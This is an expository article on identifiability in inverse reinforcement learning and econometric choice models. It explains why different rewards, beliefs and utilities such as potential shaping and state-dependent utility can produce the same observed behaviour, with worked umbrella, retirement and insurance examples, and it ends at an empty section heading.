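# Identifiability in learning models of agents: why different goals, beliefs and reasoning can explain the same choices

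## What it means for behaviour to identify a model of an agent

A hidden quantity is identifiable from a source of data if an unlimited supply of that data would leave only one value the quantity could have. Here the data are an agent's choices, and the hidden quantities are the goals, beliefs and way of reasoning that produced them. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, as long as someone explains its behaviour in these terms.

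People draw such inferences for practical reasons. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who study doctors' treatment decisions to measure how they trade risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert drivers. A log of actions is enough to describe what happened, but goals and beliefs carry over to new cases. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) write in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal, one can make reasonable predictions about situations in which nobody has yet seen it act. That only works if the observer has inferred the right goals and beliefs, and quite often several sets of them fit the log equally well.

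### From goals to choices and back

A generative model of an agent is a hypothesis about what produces its choices. It specifies the agent's goals, its beliefs and a decision procedure that turns them into action. These three parts are enough to calculate what the agent will do.

Take a person who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance with a cost of 1. Getting wet has a cost $c$, and the person believes that it will rain with probability $q$. The decision procedure is to carry the umbrella when the expected cost of leaving it at home is greater than the cost of taking it, so when

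$$q \times c > 1.$$

One person thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 and assigns getting wet a disutility of 4. Another thinks rain has a probability of 0.1 and assigns getting wet a disutility of 20. The left-hand side is 2 for both, so both carry the umbrella.

An observer who sees someone take an umbrella every morning can't tell from this which of the two people it is, and so can't tell what the person believes or how much they mind the rain. Yet the two would choose differently in other situations. If both were told that rain was certain, the first would pay up to 4 to stay dry and the second up to 20. If they had lost the umbrella and a taxi cost 10, the first would therefore walk and the second would take the taxi.

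Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses reinforcement learning, the task of finding good behaviour when the goals are given.

### Identifiable, partially identifiable, or neither

The most exact vocabulary for this comes from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counted over two dozen terms for kinds of identification in that literature and argued that they share one core idea. Start with everything that unlimited data of the given kind would teach, and call it $\varphi$. For someone who watches choices, $\varphi$ is the agent's policy: the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Every candidate model $m$ implies some policy $\varphi(m)$. Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same one,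 and so give the same probabilities to everything the observer can see. Let $\theta$ be some feature of the model that the observer cares about, such as the cost of getting wet. Then $\theta$ is identifiable if

$$\varphi(m) = \varphi(m') \quad \text{implies} \quad \theta(m) = \theta(m')$$

for every pair of candidate models. In words, models that look alike from outside must agree about $\theta$.

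Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recalls that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated a quantity as either identified or not, and made whatever assumptions they needed to identify it. But a quantity can also be partially identified. The identified set is the set of values $\theta$ takes across all the models that fit the true policy. If it contains a single value, $\theta$ is identifiable (economists say "point identified"). If it contains several values but excludes others, $\theta$ is partially identifiable, and even unlimited data would only narrow it to that set. If it excludes nothing, the data carry no information about $\theta$.

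The umbrella example shows the middle case. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a person who carries the umbrella at a cost of 1 must put the cost of getting wet above 1, which is a weak bound. Suppose the observer can also offer heavier and lighter umbrellas, and finds that the person carries any umbrella that costs less than 2 to carry and leaves the others at home. The product $q \times c$ must then be exactly 2. The cost of getting wet is still only partially identifiable: it could be 2 if rain is certain, 4 if the probability of rain is one half, 20 if it is one tenth, or any other value above 2. So the data can determine one feature of a model exactly without identifying the whole model, and that is enough for an observer who only wants to know the product.

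Both bounds depend on the assumed decision procedure. A person who habitually takes any umbrella that costs less than 2 to carry would produce the same record, and might not mind the rain at all. This is why Lewbel insists that identification always requires a model, even in a clean experiment, because some assumption has to connect what the observer sees to what the observer wants to know. This is a serious problem for inferring preferences. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) notes that many combinations of preferences and decision procedures can always explain the same behaviour. There is also a formal impossibility result for agents whose rationality is unknown.

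### Three troubles that are easy to confuse

An observer may be unable to tell two models apart because they have too little data. Suppose the person is a bit erratic and carries the umbrella on 73% of mornings. Three mornings are too few to distinguish 73% from 60%, but three thousand are enough. This kind of uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate, and statisticians have good tools for handling it.

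Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix a failure of identification, though better data could. In a 1949 thought experiment that Manski quotes, the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated identification from sampling error by supposing that the observer already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample could supply. Anything still unknown is an identification problem. Manski's own example is a survey that some people do not answer. A bigger survey brings more answers but also more people who don't answer, and if nobody knows why they don't, no sample size will reveal the average over the whole population. Similarly, watching the two umbrella carriers for a thousand more mornings would not help an observer tell them apart.

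Weak identification falls between these cases, where the data distinguish the models, but only barely. Imagine a third umbrella carrier who thinks rain has a probability of 0.1 and rates the discomfort of getting wet at 20.1, giving a product of 2.01. If umbrellas of every weight are available, this person chooses differently from the other two only on days when the discomfort of carrying one is between 2 and 2.01. Unlimited data would contain many such days, so the product is identifiable in the strict sense, but in any real sample it is effectively unidentifiable.

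The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give a more troubling example in a post on inverse reinforcement learning. Someone does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A fully correct model will be right 100% of the time, but a model with the right goal and small errors about how the tasks lead to it could fall below 99%, and so predict less accurately than the badly wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that, in real life, the way someone studies or works tends to show that it is leading somewhere, and a correct model could use that evidence. They find this reasonable but not fully reassuring, because in language modelling simple word-sequence models long predicted better than models built on grammatical structure, contrary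 to what linguistic theory would suggest.

Econometricians use "weak identification" for cases where a quantity is identifiable but the usual formulas for the margin of error are unreliable. Lewbel stresses that this depends on sample size, so a quantity weakly identified with 100 observations may be strongly identified with 1,000. Clifton uses the phrase more loosely, for the general problem of having finite data, and works out only the extreme case in which no data would help. The looser sense, data that barely distinguish the models, is enough for most purposes, but the extreme case needs different remedies. Whether a quantity is identifiable is also a separate question from whether an estimate of it is accurate. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out that an identifiable quantity can be hard to estimate, and that an estimate can be close to the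 truth even when nothing guarantees it.

### Choices that unfold over time

The umbrella decision is a single choice, but most behaviour worth explaining is a sequence in which each choice affects the next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the small standard vocabulary for describing such sequences, for both economists and machine-learning researchers.

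At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. For a bus company deciding when to replace an engine, the state is the engine's mileage and the actions are "replace" and "keep running". The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. States, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment. The reward function $r(s, a)$ represents the agent's goals by measuring how good each action in each state is for the agent. The agent chooses based on what it *believes* the transition probabilities to be. Economists often assume that these beliefs match the true frequencies, an assumption they call rational expectations.

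A discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. The agent tries to make the expected value of

$$r(s_0, a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1, a_1) + \beta^2 r(s_2, a_2) + \dots$$

as large as possible. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 today. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

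$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ and carrying on from there.

An agent that always took the action with the highest $Q$ would do the same thing every time it met the same state. Real agents do not, so most models use softmax choice, in which better actions are merely more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s, a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s, a')/\sigma\right)}.$$

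The number $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their values divided by $\sigma$. For the first two umbrella carriers, taking the umbrella has a value of −1 and leaving it a value of −2, so with $\sigma = 1$ each carries it on about 73% of mornings. If their choices were perfectly consistent, an observer could infer only that $q \times c$ is above 1. The noise helps because an observer who knows $\sigma$ can calculate $q \times c$ from how often they carry the umbrella, though not $q$ and $c$ separately.

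Softmax choice creates a small identification problem because its randomness can be explained in two ways. Economists usually attribute it to temporary influences on the agent's reward that the agent sees and the observer does not, so every choice is the best one at the time. Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that the two explanations imply the same policy when their scales are matched, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

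Rawat and Rust write the forward calculation as $\pi = f(\beta, r, p)$ and pose the inverse problem of whether $f$ can be run backwards. Without further assumptions it cannot, and counting suggests why. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten free numbers, one probability per state. The reward function has twenty, the transition probabilities have 180, and the discount factor adds one, so ten known numbers have to determine 201 unknown ones. Even if an observer already knows $\beta$ and $p$, ten probabilities have to determine twenty rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this remaining gap to the softmax formula, which depends only on differences between the values of actions. Raising every action's value in a state by the same amount therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Reward changes that shift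 values in this way are called potential shaping.

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, but actual records are less informative. Steinhardt and Evans describe a video of two pilots in a cockpit, where somebody must first work out what the actions are. If an attacker strikes one of the pilots and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether that counts as an action that bears on the pilot's values. Any software that labels the footage has to classify the reflex one way or the other before the inference of goals begins.

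### Two literatures and two uses

Economists recognised the identification problem before machine-learning researchers did, while studying markets rather than individual agents. Lewbel dates its recognition in economics to 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent, upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifting demand. By the 1990s economists were also studying the problem in models of individuals who plan ahead, known as dynamic discrete choice models. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to find reward functions from which a machine could learn to act well, since for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. According to Kang, the two fields were working on the same probabilistic model in different vocabularies. They even use "policy"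 differently, since to an economist it usually means something a government does. Machine-learning researchers now work at a scale the early economists could not have tried. Rawat and Rust cite a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, which Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips.

How much an observer needs to know about an agent depends on what the model is for. A predictive model reproduces the agent's behaviour in the conditions observed. An aligned model has goals that match the agent's own closely enough that acting on them serves the agent. A predictive model need not be aligned. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) distinguishes matching observed routes from recovering travellers' preferences. Either umbrella model predicts the second person's mornings perfectly, but an assistant that relied on the wrong one would turn down a taxi priced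 at 10 on a day of certain rain, leaving a person who would have paid 20 to walk home wet. In the case of the boring task, an assistant working from the model that is right 99% of the time would find the person more boring tasks. An aligned model can also fail to predict behaviour. A close friend may know exactly what somebody wants from life without knowing whether they will remember their umbrella.

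## Different goals behind the same policy

Suppose an observer knows an agent's exact policy, its environment, its discount factor and the decision procedure that turns its values into choices. This is far more than anyone knows about a real agent, but the observer still cannot determine the reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. Some of them describe very different goals.

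### Indifference explains everything

The most extreme case, which goes back to Ng and Russell (2000), is an agent that receives the same reward for every action in every state. The agent has no reason to prefer one course of action to another, so every policy is optimal. Complete indifference is therefore a possible explanation for any behaviour an observer sees.

Ng and Russell also worked out which other reward functions fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for an agent that earns $r(s)$ for arriving in state $s$ and always takes a best action. Let $T_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $T_a$ the table when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$ and in every state,

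$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \beta T_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0.$$

The vector $(I - \beta T_\pi)^{-1} r$ lists the discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows its policy. Multiplying it by $T_\pi - T_a$ compares the expected value of the next state under the policy with that under action $a$. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to a better state on average. Each inequality is linear in $r$, so the reward functions that satisfy them all form a solid region with flat faces. This region always contains $r = 0$, which describes an indifferent agent, and usually many other reward functions.

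Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. In the first, which they call representational ambiguity, reward functions differ only in how they are written down. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same agent as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare the constant to background income that arrives whatever the agent does, and the multiplier to a choice between dollars and cents. They also include the indifferent agent in this kind, because no experiment could rule out an agent that cares about nothing but happens to act as if it cared.

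Experimental ambiguity is more serious. It occurs when two reward functions both make the observed policy optimal in the one environment where the observer has watched the agent, but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh show that observing the agent in other well-chosen environments can remove this ambiguity.

Tran and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long it collects rewards. A traveller who gets a reward of -1 for each minute on the road will hurry home. Adding 2 to each minute's reward makes it +1, which gives the traveller a reason never to arrive.

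### What noisy choices reveal

As with the umbrella carriers, the noise in a softmax agent's choices tells an observer how much better one action is than another. With noise scale $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s, a) - Q(s, a').$$

Rawat and Rust take this as the first step in working back from the policy, but it already loses information about how good either action is and how one state compares with another, since neither can be recovered from the log-odds.

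The second difficulty is that $Q$ mixes the immediate reward of an action with the value of wherever it leads. A reward function can move value from one to the other without changing the total. To do this, choose any number $h(s)$ for each state and define a new reward function

$$r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. To see what it does to a softmax agent, one more formula is needed. The value of being in a state is

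$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s, a)/\sigma\right),$$

which is a little more than the value of the best action, by at most $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The surplus is what the agent gains from the noise.

Now guess that shaping lowers all values in a state by $h(s)$, so that $V_h(s) = V(s) - h(s)$. The value of an action under the new reward is then

$$\begin{aligned}
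Q_h(s, a) &= r_h(s, a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_h(s') \\
&= r(s, a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') - h(s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\left[V(s') - h(s')\right] \\
&= Q(s, a) - h(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The expected $h(s')$ in the reward cancels against the value of the next state. Putting $Q_h$ into the formula for $V$ gives $V(s) - h(s)$ again, so the guess is consistent. It is also the only solution, since these equations have just one whenever $\beta$ is below 1. Kang proves the result in the same way, with the opposite sign for $h$. Because $h(s)$ is the same for every action in state $s$, it drops out of the log-odds, and the policy does not change.

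This is easier to see by adding up what shaping contributes along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the agent takes. The first step contributes $\beta h(s_1) - h(s_0)$ and the second, after discounting, contributes $\beta^2 h(s_2) - \beta h(s_1)$. The two terms in $h(s_1)$ cancel, and so do the later terms along the path, leaving only $-h(s_0)$. The agent's choices can't change that term because the agent is already in $s_0$.

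### The party or the retirement

A two-state environment shows how different two such reward functions can be. In state A, the agent can stay, with reward 0, or go to state B, with reward 1. State B has one action, which has reward 0 and keeps the agent there forever. The discount factor is 0.5 and the noise scale is 1. A could represent working and B being retired, in which case the agent is rewarded for the act of retiring but not for being retired.

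Being in B is worth 0, so going is worth 1. Staying earns nothing now and leaves the agent in A one step later, so it is worth half of $V(A)$. The value of A must therefore satisfy

$$V(A) = \log\left(e^{V(A)/2} + e^{1}\right),$$

and the solution is about 1.60. Staying is then worth 0.80, going is better by 0.20, and the agent goes about 55% of the time.

Shaping this reward with $h(A) = 0$ and $h(B) = -4$ leaves the reward for staying at 0. Going now earns $1 + 0.5 \times (-4) - 0 = -1$, and each step in B earns $0 + 0.5 \times (-4) + 4 = 2$, so the new agent dislikes the party and enjoys every day of retirement. Being in B is now worth $2 + 1 + 0.5 + \dots = 4$, so going is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1$, the same as before. The equation for $V(A)$ is also unchanged, so this agent too goes about 55% of the time.

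An observer could not distinguish two such agents by when they retire, although they would behave differently if retirement were no longer permanent. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental.

Observing that the agent goes 55% of the time rules out some rewards. An agent with the same reward everywhere would go only 38% of the time, because staying keeps a choice open and a softmax agent benefits from having choices. So if an observer knows that the agent follows the softmax rule, indifference no longer explains every policy. Multiplying the rewards now changes the policy too. If the party were worth 2 instead of 1, the agent would go 69% of the time, unless the noise scale also doubled, which is the condition that Tran and colleagues attach to rescaling.

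What the observer can work out exactly is a comparison between whole plans. Write $r_{\text{go}}$, $r_B$ and $r_{\text{stay}}$ for the three rewards. Going at once earns $r_{\text{go}} + r_B$ in total, after discounting, and never going earns $2r_{\text{stay}}$. Every reward function that makes the agent go 55% of the time satisfies

$$r_{\text{go}} + r_B - 2r_{\text{stay}} = 1.$$

Any one of the three rewards could be any number. The same holds in larger environments. Shaping changes the expected total reward of every plan from a given starting state by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between plans while changing how each total is spread over time.

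### A reward function that always fits

Rawat and Rust mention a reward function that fits any softmax agent perfectly and requires no knowledge of its goals. With a noise scale of 1, it is

$$\hat r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

For any other noise scale $\sigma$, the reward is $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. To check the formula with a noise scale of 1, suppose that the future has zero value, so that $Q(s, a) = \hat r(s, a)$. The value of each state is then $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$, which is consistent with the assumption, and applying the softmax formula to $\log \pi$ returns $\pi$. The check uses neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor, so the observer could be completely wrong about both and still get a perfect fit.

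This reward function is the original one after shaping with $h = V$. All the value that the true reward function places in the future ends up in the present action. In the retirement example it gives −0.60 for going, −0.80 for staying and 0 for each step in B:

| Reward function | Staying in A | Going to B | Each step in B | Value of A | Value of B | Goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the party | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 55% |
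| Likes retirement | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1.60 | 4 | 55% |
| Log-policy | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

An agent with the log-policy reward does not plan ahead. It goes slightly more often than it stays because going has a slightly higher immediate reward. It is hard to regard this reward as an account of anyone's goals, since it only restates how often they take each action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* nevertheless makes good use of it as a convenient representative of all the reward functions that fit. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that an estimated reward is right.

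### How far the ambiguity goes

The count of ten probabilities against twenty rewards generalises. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the observer has to infer $nk$ rewards from $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which is $n$ too few, or one per state. Rawat and Rust note that if the observer already knew the reward of one action in every state, the number of unknown rewards would equal the number of independent probabilities. The retirement example has three rewards and one independent probability, and the shortfall of two matches the two numbers $h(A)$ and $h(B)$.

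Counting doesn't prove that shaping is the only ambiguity, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, do. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. They show that exactly one reward function produces that policy and also makes $v(s)$ the value of each state:

$$r(s, a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s').$$

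Half of the proof is simple. For a softmax agent $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ and solving for $r$ gives the formula with $v = V$. If two reward functions fit the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other cancels the $\log \pi$ terms, so the reward functions differ only by potential shaping, with $h$ equal to the difference between their value functions. The other half of the proof shows that every choice of $v$ gives a reward function that fits the policy, so the policy contains no information about the values of states. Setting $v = 0$ gives the log-policy reward. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make this choice by taking the probability of an action to depend only on its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming a myopic agent.

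Economists had the result earlier. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

The theorem concerns an agent with no deadline. If the retirement agents had only one step left, neither would care what B was like afterwards. The one who likes parties would go 73% of the time and the one who dreads them 27%. Cao and colleagues show that when there is a deadline, the agent's policy can determine its reward function up to a constant, provided that rewards stay the same from step to step and the observer knows what the agent gets at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must make enough difference to how long it spends in each.

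If rewards can change from one step to the next, the ambiguity returns, whether or not there is a deadline. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study this case in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowing infinitely many states and actions. For an observer who sees complete runs of behaviour, two reward functions are indistinguishable exactly when they differ by shaping, by changes to state-action pairs that the agent meets with probability zero, or by both. When the number of actions is finite, a softmax agent has some chance of choosing every available action, even the rare ones, so these pairs all belong to states the agent cannot reach. When actions are continuous, as with a steering wheel, the probability of turning it by exactly 10 degrees is zero, so even an enormous reward for that precise angle would not change the observed driving.

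Even more reward functions can explain the same choices if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to as well as on the action itself. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that only the expected reward of an action affects its value. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, an observer who sees only choices made in that environment cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 0 and 2.

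### Other kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues ask the same question of many kinds of data. They call one source no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that are indistinguishable from the first source's data are also indistinguishable from the second's. This applies the definition of identifiability, with the second source's data as the quantity to identify. They can therefore rank sources by how much an observer with unlimited data could learn from each.

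Exactly optimal actions are among the less informative kinds of data. In the example, an agent that never errs would always go to B under either of the first two reward functions. The observer could conclude only that going at once beats never going, so $r_{\text{go}} + r_B > 2r_{\text{stay}}$. The softmax agent's hesitation fixed the difference between the two sides at exactly 1, but optimal actions reveal only its sign. More generally, one can choose any values for the states, set the rewards of the best actions to agree with them, and make every other action worse by any amount, without changing which actions are optimal. If the observer sees only the paths the agent takes, the rewards in states it never visits are even less constrained, as long as they are not high enough to make the agent go there.

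Skalse and colleagues assume that when several actions are equally good, the agent takes each of them some of the time. If the agent never takes some action, this assumption rules out Ng and Russell's constant reward, which would make the agent indifferent between all actions. A constant reward can explain such behavior only if an indifferent agent may happen to do the same thing every time.

An observer can show someone two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and ask which is better, instead of watching the agent act. People who train machine-learning systems often collect such comparisons. Suppose the person compares discounted total rewards and makes softmax errors, so that the log-odds of preferring one trajectory equal the difference in totals divided by $\sigma$. What the observer can learn about the rewards then depends heavily on which trajectories they show.

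Comparisons between complete trajectories that start in A can't distinguish the lover of parties from the lover of retirement. Going at once has a total of 1 for the lover of parties and $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ for the lover of retirement, and never going has a total of 0 for both. Each would therefore prefer going at once to never going 73% of the time. Shaping also remains undetectable, because it changes the totals of all complete trajectories from A equally. If trajectories from several starting states are compared with each other, shaping is undetectable only if $h$ has the same value in all those states.

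Comparing fragments reveals much more. When asked whether the single step from A to B is better than nothing, one person says yes 73% of the time and the other 27%. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, including empty ones, determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

One might expect a person who makes no mistakes to be a better source than one who does, but the reverse is true here. Error-free comparisons give only an order. Someone who always prefers the party to nothing could value it at 1 or at 1,000. The frequency of errors shows how close two options are, as it does with softmax choice. The table gives what each source would leave undetermined about the lover of parties:

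| Unlimited supply of | Reward functions that still fit |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal actions | any with $r_{\text{go}} + r_B > 2r_{\text{stay}}$ |
| Softmax choices | any with $r_{\text{go}} + r_B - 2r_{\text{stay}} = 1$ |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories from A | any with $r_{\text{go}} + r_B > 2r_{\text{stay}}$ |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from A | any with $r_{\text{go}} + r_B - 2r_{\text{stay}} = 1$ |
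| Error-free comparisons that include fragments | $r_{\text{stay}} = r_B = 0$, with any positive $r_{\text{go}}$ |
| Noisy comparisons that include fragments | only the true one |

Two incomplete sources can complement each other. Error-free comparisons of fragments show that staying and being in B both earn 0, and softmax choices then show that going earns 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone if neither is at least as informative as the other. They also note that most sources they studied leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

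Most of these ambiguities don't matter to someone who only wants a machine to act optimally in the environment where the data was collected, since the same actions are optimal under all the reward functions that fit the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person ranks three trajectories whose total rewards could be 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a coin toss between the worst and best trajectories has an expected total of 5, so the person should prefer it to the middle trajectory only in the first case. Asking the person to compare gambles as well would resolve this ambiguity, but it would not determine the scale of the rewards or rule out shaping.

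The advantage of noisy data depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on asking about the same pair often enough to measure a frequency. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of error would not show how large a difference is, and that people are rarely either perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax. For example, if someone answers carelessly when tired, an observer who assumes softmax noise will mistake the carelessness for indifference.

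## Beliefs and desires that trade off against each other

Watching someone carry an umbrella reveals at most the product of how likely they think rain is and how much they would mind getting wet. Decision theorists have tried to measure belief more directly by offering bets. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, we can infer that they think rain has a probability of 0.3 only if a dollar is worth as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one. Someone who needs taxi money when it rains might pay 30 cents even if they think the probability is much lower.

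### Rescaling a belief

In the theory of bets, a state is one way the world might turn out, such as "it rains". A bet $f$ pays $f(s)$ in state $s$. The agent gives that state probability $\mu(s)$ and gets utility $u_s(x)$ from receiving $x$ in it. The subscript allows the same payment to be worth different amounts in different states, which economists call state-dependent utility. The agent prefers whichever bet has the higher expected utility,

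$$\sum_s \mu(s)\, u_s(f(s)).$$

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains how little an observer can learn from these preferences. Replace $\mu$ with any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some probability, and rescale the utility in each state by the ratio of the two:

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s.$$

In the expected utility, the new probability cancels the denominator, so $\tilde\mu(s)\,\tilde u_s = \mu(s)\, u_s$ in every state, and every bet is worth what it was before. An observer who knew how the agent ranked all bets still couldn't tell which belief the agent holds. The observer can't even infer from bets that the agent considers a state impossible, because an agent who ignores payments in that state may instead have no use for money if it happens.

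Utility can also depend on the state without distorting the probabilities inferred from bets. Adding a constant $k(s)$ to the utility of everything that happens in state $s$ raises the expected utility of every bet by the same amount, $\sum_s \mu(s)\,k(s)$, and so changes no choice. A football supporter may desperately want the team to win, but as long as an extra dollar is worth the same after a win as after a loss, the supporter's bets will still reveal how likely they think a win is. If the state changes the value of an extra dollar, the inferred probability can be wrong.

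### A wife's insurance policy

Tsakas illustrates this with a variant of an example from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage. A man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness that has paralysed him, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. An observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. For a premium of \$10,000, the observer offers her an insurance policy that pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. She is indifferent between buying it and not buying it.

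Suppose a dollar is worth $\gamma_1$ to her if he recovers and $\gamma_2$ if he does not, and let $\mu_1$ be her probability of recovery. If he recovers, the policy costs her \$10,000. If he doesn't, she gains \$90,000 after the premium. Indifference means that the two balance:

$$\mu_1\, \gamma_1 \times 10{,}000 = (1 - \mu_1)\, \gamma_2 \times 90{,}000.$$

If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, $\mu_1$ is 0.9. But she loves her husband, and would get more out of money that she could spend with him if he recovered. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets her actual probability of recovery at only 0.1, which fits the same indifference if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery. A factor of 81 is hard to believe, but a factor of 3 is enough to bring the probability down to 0.75. The estimate of 0.9 could also be too low, since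 she may need money more if he stays paralysed and requires expensive care.

| Her probability of recovery | Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he does not |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 81 |

In every row, the probability-weighted value of a dollar is nine times as high if he recovers as if he doesn't. More bets about his recovery would only confirm this ratio.

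### What Savage assumed

Savage's 1954 theory derives a unique belief from an agent's bets by representing the agent with a utility function that is the same in every state. This rules out the rescaling, because multiplying such a function by $\mu(s)/\tilde\mu(s)$ keeps it the same in every state only if the ratio is also the same in every state. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio must then be 1 and the two beliefs are the same.

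The theory also includes conditions on choice that an observer can test. P3 requires that if an agent prefers one prize to another, it does so whichever state the prize arrives in. P4 requires that the event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. An agent can pass both tests and still have a utility function that depends on the state.

The wife might give recovery a probability of 0.5 and value a dollar nine times as much if it happens. She prefers more money to less in both states, as P3 requires. She also satisfies P4, because $0.5 \times 9$ is greater than $0.5 \times 1$ and she therefore prefers betting on recovery to betting against it, whatever the prize. An observer who follows Savage will conclude that she thinks recovery has a probability of 0.9 and values money equally in both states. Both conclusions are false, even though together they predict all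 of her bets. As Tsakas puts it, the tests establish that some description with state-independent utility exists. Treating that description as the true one is a separate assumption, which no bet about the husband's health can test.

An agent's choices can fail the tests even when her taste for money is the same in both states. Suppose the wife's utility for a total sum is its square in either state, but she will receive \$10,000 that the observer doesn't know about if her husband recovers. She thinks recovery has a probability of 0.4. In thousands of dollars, a prize of $x$ for recovery adds $0.4 \times (20x + x^2)$ to her expected utility, and the same prize for continued paralysis adds $0.6 \times x^2$. She would rather bet on recovery for prizes below \$40,000 and against it for larger ones. This violates P4, so the observer can tell that something is wrong, whereas the choices of the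 agent whose money is nine times as useful in one state don't violate it.

The Savage description predicts an agent's choices between bets whether or not its probabilities are the agent's real ones. Tsakas reports an early view among theorists that the difference therefore doesn't matter. That is a fair defence of a predictive model, but people often want to know beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices plans to act on the answer and doesn't care how the expert would bet.

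An experimenter who studies political bias has a similar problem. Imagine that a Democrat and a Republican both give each party a 50% chance of winning an election, and each would value a dollar one and a half times as much if their own side won. Each would bet as if their own side had a 60% chance, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that their beliefs were polarised. In his letters to Aumann, Savage accepted that the problem was serious, but he was willing to live with it "until something better comes along". Tsakas proposes adding bets on a second uncertain fact in which the agent has no stake.

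### Estimates that depend on three things

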